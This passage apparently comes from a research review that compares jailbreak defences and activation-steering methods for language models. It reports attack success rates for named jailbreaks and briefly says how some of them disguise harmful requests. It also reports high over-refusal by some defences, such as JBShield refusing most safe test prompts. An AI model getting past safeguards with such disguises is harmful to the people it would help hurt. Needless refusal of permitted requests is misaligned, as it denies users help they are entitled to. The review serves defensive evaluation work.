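Attention entropy alone does not reliably indicate harm. It separated harmful requests from mathematics problems almost perfectly at many layers, but at many layers it did little better than chance at separating them from ordinary harmless instructions. The researchers also tested a version of C_t as a jailbreak alarm, without changing the model's activations. When high values triggered the alarm, as they trigger the intervention in TERM, it caught almost none of the attacks. After they adjusted the direction of the signal, the alarm caught 77.3% within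 32 tokens. TERM therefore can't work simply by detecting jailbreaks from their high C_t values and blocking them.

### Uneven gains on other models

TERM's benefit varies widely between models, even within one family. Among the Qwen3 models, it reduced attack success from 55.4% to 13.0% at 1.7 billion parameters but only from 33.3% to 31.6% at 8 billion. On Gemma3-4B, attack success fell from 57.3% to 36.7%, while over-refusal rose from 8.7% to 11.7%.

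TERM had little room to improve the more recent Qwen3.5-9B. Attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time without a defence and 4.4% with TERM, a difference of about seven prompts out of 650. Most of the remaining successes came from ReNeLLM, which disguises requests as other tasks and still worked on 28% of its prompts.

TERM also made the model less safe against some prompts, which the averages do not show. On Qwen3-14B, 15.9% of all attack prompts changed from successful to blocked, but 8.6% changed from blocked to successful. Dang and colleagues found such reversals in all five Qwen3 models they checked this way.

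Every defence was tested against the same attacks, so none of the attacks was adapted to TERM. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers and attacks spread over several turns to future work. No GCG attack succeeded against TERM on Llama, but some may if an attacker optimises the strings with TERM running, as happened with the fixed refusal vector.

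## Safety prompts and steering tested against the same jailbreaks

AlphaSteer and TERM each reduced attack success to a few per cent on some models, but neither method's own experiments included a plain safety prompt for comparison. A developer can add a safety prompt in minutes, so steering needs to offer something the prompt does not. Two studies from 2026 test both kinds of defence on the same models with the same jailbreaks. One adds a steering vector to a model that already has a safety prompt, and the other compares 16 defences.

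### A vector taken from a safety prompt

Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guard*, tested Qwen3 reasoning models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their prompt is a version of Self-Reminder with text on both sides of the user's message. To build the vector, they ran each model on 1,000 harmful instructions with and without this reminder, and averaged the activations at the last input token:

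v = μ_with reminder − μ_without reminder

When a user sends a message, the model receives the reminder and the code also adds the vector:

h′ = h_with reminder + αv

Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) without the reminder and (1, 2) with it, so v = (0, 2). A steering strength of 0.3 moves the average from (1, 2) to (1, 2.6), as if the reminder had 30% more effect at that layer. Zheng, Xu and colleagues used this strength at three neighbouring layers in the 4B and 14B models, and 0.5 at one layer in the 8B model. They chose the layers and strengths using another 200 harmful instructions and no harmless prompts. The vector is also the same for every prompt, so nothing in the method specifically prevents over-refusal.

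Their Self-Reminder baseline uses the same reminder without the vector. Any difference between it and Self-Guard is therefore due to the vector.

The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three runs. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests in plain wording. WildJailbreak and FORTRESS are fixed collections of adversarial prompts, while PAIR adapts its prompts to the model under attack.

| Model | Defence | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | PAIR | XSTest F1 |
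|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.8% | 44.3% | 52.0% | 53% | 0.861 |
| | AlphaSteer | 39.5% | 43.9% | 45.2% | 50% | 0.863 |
| | Reminder | 12.0% | 16.9% | 24.4% | 7% | 0.925 |
| | Reminder and vector | 4.8% | 12.9% | 17.4% | 3% | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.5% | 40.3% | 52.2% | 53% | 0.831 |
| | AlphaSteer | 36.3% | 44.6% | 56.9% | 40% | 0.845 |
| | Reminder | 10.5% | 10.4% | 19.2% | 9% | 0.926 |
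| | Reminder and vector | 5.0% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 5% | 0.920 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 38.0% | 33.1% | 47.2% | 37% | 0.871 |
| | AlphaSteer | 30.8% | 27.7% | 41.4% | 15% | 0.874 |
| | Reminder | 6.8% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 1% | 0.931 |
| | Reminder and vector | 3.0% | 4.8% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.910 |

On HarmBench, the reminder accounted for 80% to 89% of the total reduction in harmful answers, depending on the model. The vector then stopped more than half of the harmful answers that remained. The vector helped less with disguised requests, stopping about a quarter of the remaining harmful answers on WildJailbreak and 17% to 29% on FORTRESS.

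The vector also lowered the XSTest score on all three models. This score, F1, combines two kinds of error: refusing safe prompts and answering unsafe ones. If refusals count as the positive class, the formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of unsafe prompts refused, FP the number of safe prompts refused and FN the number of unsafe prompts answered. If the 4B model refused all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a score of 0.925 would mean about 32 needless refusals among the 250 safe prompts, and 0.893 would mean about 48. The real numbers are probably somewhat lower, because the model may also have answered some unsafe prompts. The formula also explains how the reminder could raise the score above that of the undefended model. It made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, which can hide an increase in needless refusals.

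A different prompt might have worked as well as the vector. Zheng, Xu and colleagues also tested ReasoningGuard, which they class as a prompt-based method because it injects safety text into the model's chain of thought. On HarmBench, the attack success rate with ReasoningGuard was 9.0% on the 4B model, 3.5% on the 8B and 1.5% on the 14B, which was better than Self-Guard on the two larger models. ReasoningGuard also did slightly better than Self-Guard on FORTRESS at every model size. Self-Guard did better against PAIR, most clearly on the 14B model, where PAIR succeeded 1% of the time against Self-Guard and 9% against ReasoningGuard. The study did not combine ReasoningGuard with a vector.

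### Does the model notice the harm?

Zheng, Xu and colleagues attribute their results to a gap between noticing harm and acting on it. In one example, a user asks for a blog post promoting an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia. With the reminder alone, the 14B model mentions in its chain of thought the need to avoid misleading people, but then looks for a compromise and writes a post full of invented testimonials. With the vector added, its chain of thought includes the same concern, and the model declines.

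To measure the gap, they counted a model as aware of a risk if its chain of thought contained a word from a list that includes "harmful", "illegal" and "misleading". With the reminder, the models almost always used such a word but still answered some harmful requests. This would fit the earlier finding by Zheng, Yin and colleagues that safety prompts work mainly by making refusal more likely.

But the word count probably overstates awareness. The reminder itself contains "harmful" and "misleading", so a model that only repeats its instructions would count as aware of the risk.

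Another test has a similar weakness. Zheng, Xu and colleagues measured the probability that a word from a refusal list directly follows a word from the awareness list. The vector raised this probability for every model and benchmark. But the refusal list includes "so", "therefore" and "thus", which can just as easily introduce a decision to help. The lower attack success rates are better evidence that the vector makes refusal more likely.

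### AlphaSteer on reasoning models

Sheng and colleagues had left open whether AlphaSteer works on reasoning models, and in the *Self-Guard* experiments it mostly did not. Attack success on HarmBench fell by about one percentage point on the 4B model, rose slightly on the 8B and fell by about seven points on the 14B. The clearest benefit was against PAIR on the 14B model, where AlphaSteer reduced attack success from 37% to 15%, but the reminder alone reduced it to 1%.

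AlphaSteer also damaged the models' reasoning, although its null-space constraint exists to prevent such damage. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, undefended | AlphaSteer | Self-Guard | AIME 2024, undefended | AlphaSteer | Self-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.6% | 73.4% | 90.6% | 73.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 65.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
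| Qwen3-14B | 92.8% | 73.4% | 92.8% | 80.0% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

A lack of mathematics problems in the harmless data is probably not the cause, because AlphaSteer barely affected mathematics scores on ordinary chat models even when Sheng and colleagues left those problems out. The chain of thought is a more likely cause. AlphaSteer computes its protected directions from the last token of each harmless prompt, but a reasoning model may then write thousands more tokens, whose activations could lie partly outside those directions. If the code steers these tokens too, small errors could add up. The protected directions would also need to be computed from the chain of thought, which nobody appears to have tried.

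Poor settings are another possible explanation. The right steering strength for AlphaSteer varies several-fold between models, and *Self-Guard* does not report the strength it used. But a strength set too low would not explain the loss in mathematics. The two papers also share four authors, which makes a basic mistake in running AlphaSteer less likely.

### Sixteen defences on one Llama model

Mia and colleagues ran nine kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 50 harmful requests for each. Llama was part of an agent with tools and memory, in which a separate Qwen model decided when to use a tool. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and people checked its verdicts.

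The activation-based defence that did best against these jailbreaks comes from *JBShield* (2025). JBShield represents two concepts as directions in the activations. One, the toxic concept, reflects harmful content. The other, the jailbreak concept, reflects the disguise around it. When both are active, JBShield treats the prompt as a jailbreak, strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept. In simplified form, the change is

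h′ = h + a·v_toxic − b·v_jailbreak

where a and b are steering strengths. If the toxic concept lies along (1, 0) and the jailbreak concept along (0, 1), strengths of 2 would turn the activation (1, 3) into (3, 1). The model should then recognise the harm and refuse. This combines two approaches that Ball and colleagues studied separately, restoring the signal of harmfulness and subtracting a jailbreak vector.

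Average attack success across five models rose to 12% without the toxic part and to 13% without the jailbreak part, so both parts matter. Weakening the jailbreak concept mattered more for Vicuna-13B, and strengthening the toxic concept mattered more for Mistral-7B. *JBShield* also reports that the defence remained effective against three attacks adapted to it, tested with 50 prompts for each model.

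The next table compares JBShield with four safety prompts and SafeProbing. SafeProbing checks the model's own safety signals while the model writes, and is neither a safety prompt nor steering. The utility score is the average of a judge's scores for relevance, quality and helpfulness on the safe XSTest prompts. Mia and colleagues ran the jailbreaks only on Llama, so the columns for the newer Qwen3.5-4B cover only XSTest.

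| Defence | Llama: average success of nine jailbreaks | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: utility | Qwen3.5-4B: over-refusal | Qwen3.5-4B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 76.0 | 2.4% | 76.4 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 75.3 | 4.8% | 81.6 |
| Goal prioritisation | 6.2% | 17.6% | 63.2 | 7.2% | 69.6 |
| In-context defence | 20.2% | 7.2% | 76.5 | 7.6% | 72.9 |
| Robust prompt optimisation | 10.0% | 57.2% | 52.7 | 16.0% | 64.3 |
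| JBShield | 3.6% | 87.6% | 32.2 | 39.6% | 56.2 |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 74.6 | 7.6% | 72.0 |

JBShield let through 16 of the 450 jailbreaks and Self-Reminder let through 29. The two had identical results on seven of the nine attacks. The difference came from CodeChameleon, which wraps the request in code, and DeepInception, which hides it in layers of fiction. JBShield stopped all of these, while Self-Reminder let through nine CodeChameleon jailbreaks and four DeepInception ones. AutoDAN, which searches automatically for a readable jailbreak, succeeded 20% of the time against both defences.

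JBShield's small advantage came with far more needless refusals. It refused 219 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts on Llama, compared with 55 for Self-Reminder and 20 for the undefended model. On Qwen3.5-4B, it refused 99, compared with 12 for Self-Reminder. Since JBShield is meant to act only when it finds both concepts, it may be detecting them in many harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. Mia and colleagues may also have calibrated the method less well than its developers did. *JBShield* measured ordinary performance on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions would rarely reveal needless refusals.

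Self-Reminder hardly lowered Llama's utility score, even though over-refusal nearly tripled. This is probably because Mia and colleagues count partial refusals as over-refusals, and an answer with both a warning and real help can still score well for utility.

Of the other prompts, in-context defence affected harmless requests least but left Llama vulnerable to AutoDAN (66%) and CodeChameleon (46%). Robust prompt optimisation made Llama refuse more than half of the safe prompts, a much larger effect than Zhou, Li and Wang had reported.

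SafeProbing had the best balance on Llama between stopping jailbreaks and answering safe prompts. It stopped slightly more jailbreaks than Self-Reminder and refused fewer safe prompts than the undefended model. A developer with access to a model's internals therefore has an alternative to both safety prompts and steering.

Qwen3.5-4B needed little defence against plainly worded harmful prompts. It gave harmful help on 3.7% of the unsafe XSTest prompts without a defence and on 1.0% with either Self-Reminder or JBShield, a difference of about five prompts. These results do not show how well either defence would protect this model against jailbreaks.

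### Time and tokens

Safety prompts make the input longer. In the experiments by Mia and colleagues, Llama used an average of 298 tokens per request without a defence, 321 with Self-Reminder, 506 with in-context defence and 1,035 with goal prioritisation. The extra tokens had little effect on speed. A full response took 13.6 seconds without a defence, 14.7 with Self-Reminder and 14.3 with goal prioritisation. Self-Reminder's extra second came from the agent's tools, and Llama's own answers took slightly less time than without a defence.

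Robust prompt optimisation was much slower, at 149.7 seconds and 3,007 tokens. Attaching a finished suffix should take almost no time, so Mia and colleagues may have included the search for the suffix in these figures.

Mia and colleagues warn that restrictive defences can look efficient because a refusal is much shorter than an answer. With JBShield, Llama took 11.0 seconds and 159 tokens per request, but it refused most safe prompts. JBShield reduced Qwen3.5-4B's response time from 72.4 to 52.9 seconds. SafeProbing added about two seconds on Llama but nearly doubled the response time on Qwen3.5-4B, to 140.7 seconds.

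Steering requires little computation. Adding a fixed vector to one of Llama's activations takes 4,096 additions. AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which takes about 17 million multiplications per token in each steered layer. A Llama layer has roughly 220 million weights, so AlphaSteer adds about 8% to the computation in each layer it steers. Sheng and colleagues consider this negligible.

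### Why scores from different papers do not line up

Attacks on Llama succeeded 6.4% of the time with Self-Reminder and roughly 8% of the time with AlphaSteer. These rates are informative only alongside their baselines, the success rates without a defence, which vary widely between studies. The table gives the baselines that three research groups measured.

| Attack | Llama, Sheng and colleagues | Llama, Dang and colleagues | Llama, Mia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Dang and colleagues |
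|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 8% | 43% | not tested | 75% | 8% |
| AutoDAN | 52% | 70% | 76% | 98% | 53% |
| Cipher | 100% | 100% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| GCG | 42% | 40% | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Jailbroken | 25% | 39% | 22% | 29% | 54% |
| PAIR | 55% | not tested | 22% | 81% | not tested |
| ReNeLLM | 72% | 63% | not tested | 96% | 97% |

Some variation between results is normal because GCG and PAIR generate new attack text each time, so one group may end up with stronger prompts than another. Mia and colleagues also tested Llama inside an agent, which may have changed its input. GCG had a 0% success rate against their undefended model, so their experiment can't show whether any defence helps against it.

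The difference between the two groups' results for AIM is harder to explain, because AIM is a handwritten role-play prompt that stays the same for every request. On Qwen, it succeeded 75% of the time for Sheng and colleagues and 8% of the time for Dang and colleagues. On Llama, Sheng and colleagues had the lower success rate, at 8% compared with 43%.

A stricter judge is unlikely to have caused the gap, because both groups used GPT-4o and a difference in strictness should push both models' results in the same direction. Different chat formatting also seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. For undefended Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the two groups' compliance rates on the safe XSTest prompts differ by about one percentage point or less, and badly formatted inputs would probably have changed those rates too.

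The wording of the attack is a more plausible explanation. Sheng and colleagues took AIM from a public website, while Dang and colleagues cite a research collection of jailbreaks found online. Different versions of the prompt could affect the two models differently. The groups may also have paired AIM with different harmful questions or placed it in a different part of the input.

### Were TERM's baselines measured in the same way?

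Another possible problem with *TERM* is that its average attack success and over-refusal rates match those in AdaSteer's own paper to the first decimal place, both for undefended Qwen and Gemma and for AdaSteer on all three main models. Dang and colleagues may have reused those results or run the same prompts with the same settings.

Their ablation tests on Llama make reuse more likely. Without reversing a layer's update, TERM barely lowered average attack success, but its results on individual attacks looked completely different from the undefended model's.

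| Attack on Llama | Undefended model | TERM without reversal |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 43% | 100% |
| Cipher | 100% | 1% |

The simplest explanation for these opposite effects is that the undefended results for the three main models come from a different experimental set-up. A defence that barely changes the average could still have opposite effects on two attacks, but the version without normalisation, which is also too weak to help on average, gave the same figures for both. Cipher also succeeded on only 1% to 9% of prompts against the nine other undefended models that Dang and colleagues tested, including one with 0.6 billion parameters.

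Dang and colleagues state that they used identical prompts and settings for every defence. TERM's overall benefit on Llama is probably real, since the full method stopped far more attacks than the version without reversal. Its lead over AdaSteer is less certain, because it was only about five percentage points on Llama, and a change in the prompts or their formatting could easily produce a difference of that size.

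The two groups also report different results for older steering methods. On Qwen2.5-7B with Surgical, Sheng and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 19.7%, while Dang and colleagues measured 60.0%. Surgical therefore appears fairly effective in the first paper and almost ineffective in the second. The averages cover slightly different attacks, and each group had to choose its own steering settings.

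Relative reductions in attack success are also hard to compare between the two sets of experiments, because the attacks differed. Self-Reminder cut average attack success on Llama by 81% in the experiments by Mia and colleagues, and AlphaSteer cut it by about 84% in the AlphaSteer paper's experiments. The defences also failed against different attacks. Cipher never succeeded against Self-Reminder but succeeded 37% of the time against AlphaSteer. AutoDAN succeeded 20% of the time against Self-Reminder and 1% of the time against AlphaSteer.

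### The missing comparisons

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with other steering methods and with two kinds of additional training, but not with a safety prompt. Only *Self-Guard* compares AlphaSteer directly with prompts. It tested them on reasoning models, where AlphaSteer did clearly worse than the prompts. There is no direct comparison on ordinary chat models, where AlphaSteer performed best.

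Dang and colleagues did not test a plain safety prompt either. Their closest baselines were two methods that run the model with differently worded prompts and use the contrast to choose each token. Neither *Self-Guard* nor the comparison of 16 defences includes TERM, AdaSteer, CAST or activation capping. Both also largely omit the strongest prompts. *Self-Guard* tested a simple reminder and ReasoningGuard, but not goal prioritisation or an optimised prompt such as DRO.

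The evidence also lacks a comparison of safety prompts and steering on agents. Mia and colleagues tested Self-Reminder and three other defences against attacks on an agent's plans and memory, but included no steering method. One attack, which broke harmful tasks into steps, made 91.5% of the agent's plans unsafe, and Self-Reminder reduced this only to 89.4%. Steering changes activations at every step, so it might prevent more unsafe plans, but it might also interfere with harmless ones.

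A fair test would run the leading steering methods and the strongest prompts on the same current models, with the same attack texts and judge. It would combine each steering method with a good prompt, as *Self-Guard* did, because a developer who can steer a model can also prompt it. It would also let attackers optimise their jailbreaks against each defence. The GCG and PAIR prompts in *Self-Guard* were tailored to each model but apparently not to each defence, so its low attack success rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about the steering vector.

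## Steering a model away from toxic text

A defence against toxic text has to change the wording while the model keeps writing, so steering too strongly visibly affects the text. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL with a vector for the topic of weddings at a strength of 100, and the model wrote broken sentences that kept returning to a wedding. Weaker steering can produce text that is fluent and free of insults but doesn't fit the prompt. With a vector pointing from hate towards love, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

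### Adding "Love" and subtracting "Hate"

Turner and colleagues call their method Activation Addition. It needs only two short prompts and no training. The developer runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", records the activations at one layer, and adds the difference to those of the user's prompt:

h′ = h + α(h_Love − h_Hate)

If one of the two words has fewer tokens, the developer pads it with spaces. The code adds the difference between the words' activations only at the start of the user's prompt, and attention carries the effect to later tokens. The subtraction matters, since GPT-2-XL still continued "I hate you because" with abuse when the researchers added "Love" without subtracting "Hate".

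The test of the love–hate vector used 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The models were OPT-6.7B and, in a later revision of the paper, Llama-3-8B. Perspective API scored the toxicity of each continuation, and its perplexity was calculated with another language model. Relevance was measured as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the continuation.

| Model | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance |
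|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | None | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT | Activation Addition | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| OPT | Prompting, copied from an earlier paper | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| Llama-3-8B | Activation Addition | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Steering lowered OPT's toxicity by 16% but raised its perplexity by more than 50%. Both effects were small on Llama-3. Turner and colleagues also found almost no loss of factual knowledge, but they tested that with the wedding vector on GPT-2-XL.

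The poor result for safety prompts in the prompting row comes from a different experiment. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) put a sentence before each prompt stating that the following text "does not perpetuate negative stereotypes", makes no threats and contains no sexual or profane language. They tested this on OPT, a base model, which is trained to predict text and not to follow instructions. Adding the sentence made OPT's score worse, raising it from 0.152 to 0.200.

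Pei and colleagues measured a perplexity of 49.9 for OPT without any defence, compared with 8.9 in Turner and colleagues' study. Most of this gap probably comes from how they sampled tokens. Pei and colleagues sampled from the model's whole vocabulary, while Turner and colleagues sampled only from the few most probable tokens and penalised repetition. They also used different models to compute perplexity. The row therefore shows only that a negative instruction backfired in one base model, not how Activation Addition compares with a safety prompt in a chat model.

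The same mismatch affects the comparison with PREADD, Pei and colleagues' method. PREADD runs the model with and without a sentence that encourages toxic text, then lowers the probability of the tokens that the sentence made more likely. Its best score was 0.122, slightly worse than Activation Addition's 0.112. But relative to each study's undefended model, PREADD reduced toxicity by 20% and Activation Addition by 16%.

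### Choosing which attention heads to steer

Later methods are designed to alter less of the model. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers the outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. An older way to choose heads is to train a classifier on each head's output and keep the heads whose classifiers best recognise toxic sentences. But this might select heads that track a topic that often comes with insults and don't help produce the insults.

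Wang and colleagues rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

PNS = P(toxic with the feature, and not toxic without it)

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0.3 if adding or removing a feature would decide whether the text is toxic in 30 of 100 cases. Nobody can observe the same case both with and without the feature, so the researchers estimate a lower bound on the PNS. They fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output and a summary of what the heads have in common, such as the topic. The ranking of heads is causal only if that summary captures the shared influences, which they do not claim to have proved.

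For each chosen head, the code then changes the output z:

z′ = z + ασv

Here v is the average difference between non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences, and σ measures how much the head's output normally varies in that direction.

Steering 36 heads chosen by a causal ranking reduced Llama-3-8B's toxicity on one dataset from 0.250 to 0.183, while perplexity stayed at 13.0. Choosing the heads by classifier accuracy instead gave a toxicity of 0.208 and a perplexity of 19.4. The causal ranking gave lower toxicity in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though often by a small margin. Human ratings of a sample of 60 texts also favoured the causal ranking, but the difference was about one text at most.

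### Building the vector from similar examples

Toxic language takes many forms, and a single average may suit none of them well. For each input, Wang and colleagues therefore look up the most similar stored examples and average their differences, giving more weight to closer matches:

v_local = Σ w_j d_j, with w_j = e^(τs_j) / Σ e^(τs_m)

For example j, d_j is the non-toxic output minus the toxic one, and s_j is its similarity to the input. The number τ sets how strongly the closest examples dominate. The final vector mixes in the overall average:

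v = (1 − λ)v_local + λv_global

Suppose two neighbours have differences of (2, 0) and (0, 2), with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The local vector is (1.5, 0.5). If the overall average is (1, 1) and λ is 0.25, the final vector is (1.375, 0.625).

The best local version lowered Llama's toxicity only slightly, to 0.173 from 0.183 with the single average vector, and perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8. That version used 256 neighbours, the most that Wang and colleagues tried. Using 64 neighbours tailored the vector more narrowly to the input, but toxicity was 0.236, higher than with the single average. Searching for neighbours also slows the model down.

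### How to read a curve of toxicity against perplexity

Any steering method can reach a lower toxicity score at a higher strength, so a single score does not show which method is better. Researchers instead test several strengths and plot toxicity against perplexity. The best results are low on both. The table gives points of this kind for Llama-3-8B, from tests by Wang and colleagues on ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

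| Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.386 | 13.3 | 1.28 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.298 | 14.5 | 1.24 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

In the table, toxicity first falls by 37%, to 0.298, while perplexity rises by only 1.5 points. The next reduction, to 0.226, raises perplexity by more than 7 points and cuts fluency by a third. The last setting almost eliminates toxicity, but a fluency of 0.45 means that most of the text is broken. A sensible developer would stop at 0.298, before quality drops sharply.

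One way to compare two methods is to draw both curves and see which has lower toxicity at the same perplexity. Another is to set a limit on perplexity. If it may rise by at most 5%, to 13.65, the best setting in the table is 36 heads at strength 5. If it may rise to 15, the best is 18 heads at strength 10. Which method is better can depend on the limit, which is a reason to prefer comparing the whole curves.

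Each model also needs its own curve. Steering 18 heads at strength 5 left Qwen-7B's perplexity at 12.5, but it drove Mistral-7B's to 71.8.

### Scaling the push to the need

CAST switches the push fully on or off. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, vary its size instead:

h′ = h + g(h)αv, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ · h + b)))

The gate g(h) estimates the probability that an activation comes from toxic text and scales the push by that amount, so a token with a gate value of 0.9 receives 90% of the push. The researchers fit the gate's parameters, θ and b, separately for each layer, using only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had marked which words made it toxic. They then reduced each average to five principal components, because with thousands of dimensions and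 only 64 examples, a classifier could separate the groups by chance. The same gate can control other kinds of steering, including LinEAS, which trains its changes to all layers together.

They tested the method on a separate set of prompts designed to elicit toxic text. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%. Each table cell gives toxicity, perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

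| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% / 13.65 / 60.8% | 18.5% / 14.81 / 53.1% | 29.4% / 10.66 / 74.2% |
| Fixed vector | 13.7% / 14.27 / 60.0% | 4.5% / 15.52 / 51.8% | 14.2% / 11.12 / 73.1% |
| Scaled vector | 8.6% / 14.16 / 59.8% | 3.5% / 14.78 / 51.8% | 9.8% / 11.02 / 73.0% |
| CAST | 11.5% / 14.28 / 59.1% | 14.1% / 14.83 / 53.1% | 11.1% / 11.12 / 74.3% |
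| AlphaSteer | 11.4% / 14.19 / 60.0% | 6.9% / 15.33 / 52.9% | 16.3% / 11.08 / 72.7% |

Scaling the vector reduced toxicity on all three models, with a similar loss in their other abilities. AlphaSteer did much better than a fixed vector in the jailbreak tests, but did worse on toxicity for two of the three models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that AlphaSteer has far more parameters to fit, so it can overfit when there are few examples. The gate adds little delay. Qwen2.5-7B generated 26.2 tokens per second without steering, 25.6 with a fixed vector and 24.6 with a scaled one.

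To show the effect without printing offensive text, the researchers also steered a model away from bananas. They gave it a fairy tale about an old man in a forest to continue. With a fixed vector, the model wrote remarks about computer code instead. With the gate, it continued the story even at twice the steering strength.

### Steering only some of the numbers in an activation

The gate decides how strongly to steer a token, but the push still changes every number in the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two tests for each number, or dimension:

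h′ = h + αg(h)(m ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of m is 1 if its dimension passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

The first test checks whether the dimension carries any information about toxicity. The developer compares its values in 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic examples. If a random toxic example has a higher value than a random non-toxic one about half the time, the dimension is uninformative. With this many examples, the method keeps dimensions where the toxic example has the higher value less than about 46% or more than about 54% of the time.

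The second test depends on the current token. The method fits a bell curve to the dimension's toxic values and another to its non-toxic values. It steers only if the current value is more probable under the toxic curve. In this example, the curves all have the same width.

| Dimension | Toxic average | Non-toxic average | Current value | Full push | Push applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
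| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

Dimension 2 is informative, but its value already looks non-toxic, so pushing it further would only disturb the model. Dimension 3 fails the first test because it differs too little between toxic and non-toxic text.

Fereidouni and colleagues gave two chat models 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled 10 continuations of each. They applied the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, but scored MMLU by the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

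| Method | Gemma-3-4B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU | Qwen3-1.7B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 | 6.42% | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| Scaled vector | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 | 4.06% | 13.80 | 0.545 |
| Scaled vector, second test only | 1.26% | 15.29 | 0.572 | 1.86% | 14.08 | 0.540 |
| Scaled vector, both tests | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 | 2.32% | 14.07 | 0.538 |

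On Gemma, toxic continuations fell from 326 out of 5,000 to 176 with the scaled vector and to 24 (0.48%) with both tests. Most of the improvement came from the second test, and on Qwen the first test made the result slightly worse. The researchers chose the first test's cut-off using this same Gemma experiment, but this matters little because the other cut-offs they tried gave similar toxicity rates, between 0.40% and 0.70%.

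A more serious doubt is whether the detoxified text is still coherent. Both this study and the one by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measure perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, where a good gate stays nearly closed. A method could therefore score well there and still produce nonsense whenever the gate opens. In the banana experiment, for example, the model with the scaled vector responded to a prompt about a monkey eating bananas with a passage about text files that avoided bananas but was garbled. Neither study's main comparison includes a fluency score for the continuations of toxic prompts, so some of the apparent gain could come from incoherent text.

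### Suppressing toxicity features

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, use sparse autoencoders to find what to suppress. They fed a list of insults and profanities through public autoencoders, noted which features responded, and discarded those whose descriptions had nothing to do with toxicity. Each remaining feature f has a direction v_f in the residual stream, which they subtract:

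h′ = h − αa_f m_f v_f

Here a_f is the feature's highest activity in the autoencoder's training data. In the constant version, m_f is always 1. In the per-token version, m_f is 1 only at tokens where the feature is active, and the method can subtract several features at once. A third version steers the whole input if any of its tokens activates the feature.

The test used 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured toxicity with an open-source classifier. Constant steering with one feature brought GPT-2 Small's toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but almost all its text was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. On Gemma-2-2B, the same approach lowered toxicity to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, with about the same fluency as without steering. The reason for the contrast is unclear because Gemma is a much larger model and its autoencoder has a different design.

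Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of 250 continuations instead of using perplexity, because a continuation of an offensive prompt can be improbable even when it reads well. They also used seven standard language benchmarks in place of MMLU. At the highest steering strength, GPT-2's largest drop was about 6%, on a test of yes-or-no questions, and Gemma's was about 2%. GPT-2 kept most of its benchmark performance even though steering at that strength ruined its writing. These benchmarks mostly compare the probabilities of given answers, so a model can do well on them without writing a sentence. A stable MMLU score doesn't show that a model still writes well either.

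Replacing Gemma's 16,000-feature autoencoder with a 65,000-feature one raised toxicity after steering by 0.062 on average, because the larger autoencoder split toxic concepts into narrower features. Subtracting the narrower features together reduced the difference between the two autoencoders to 0.01.

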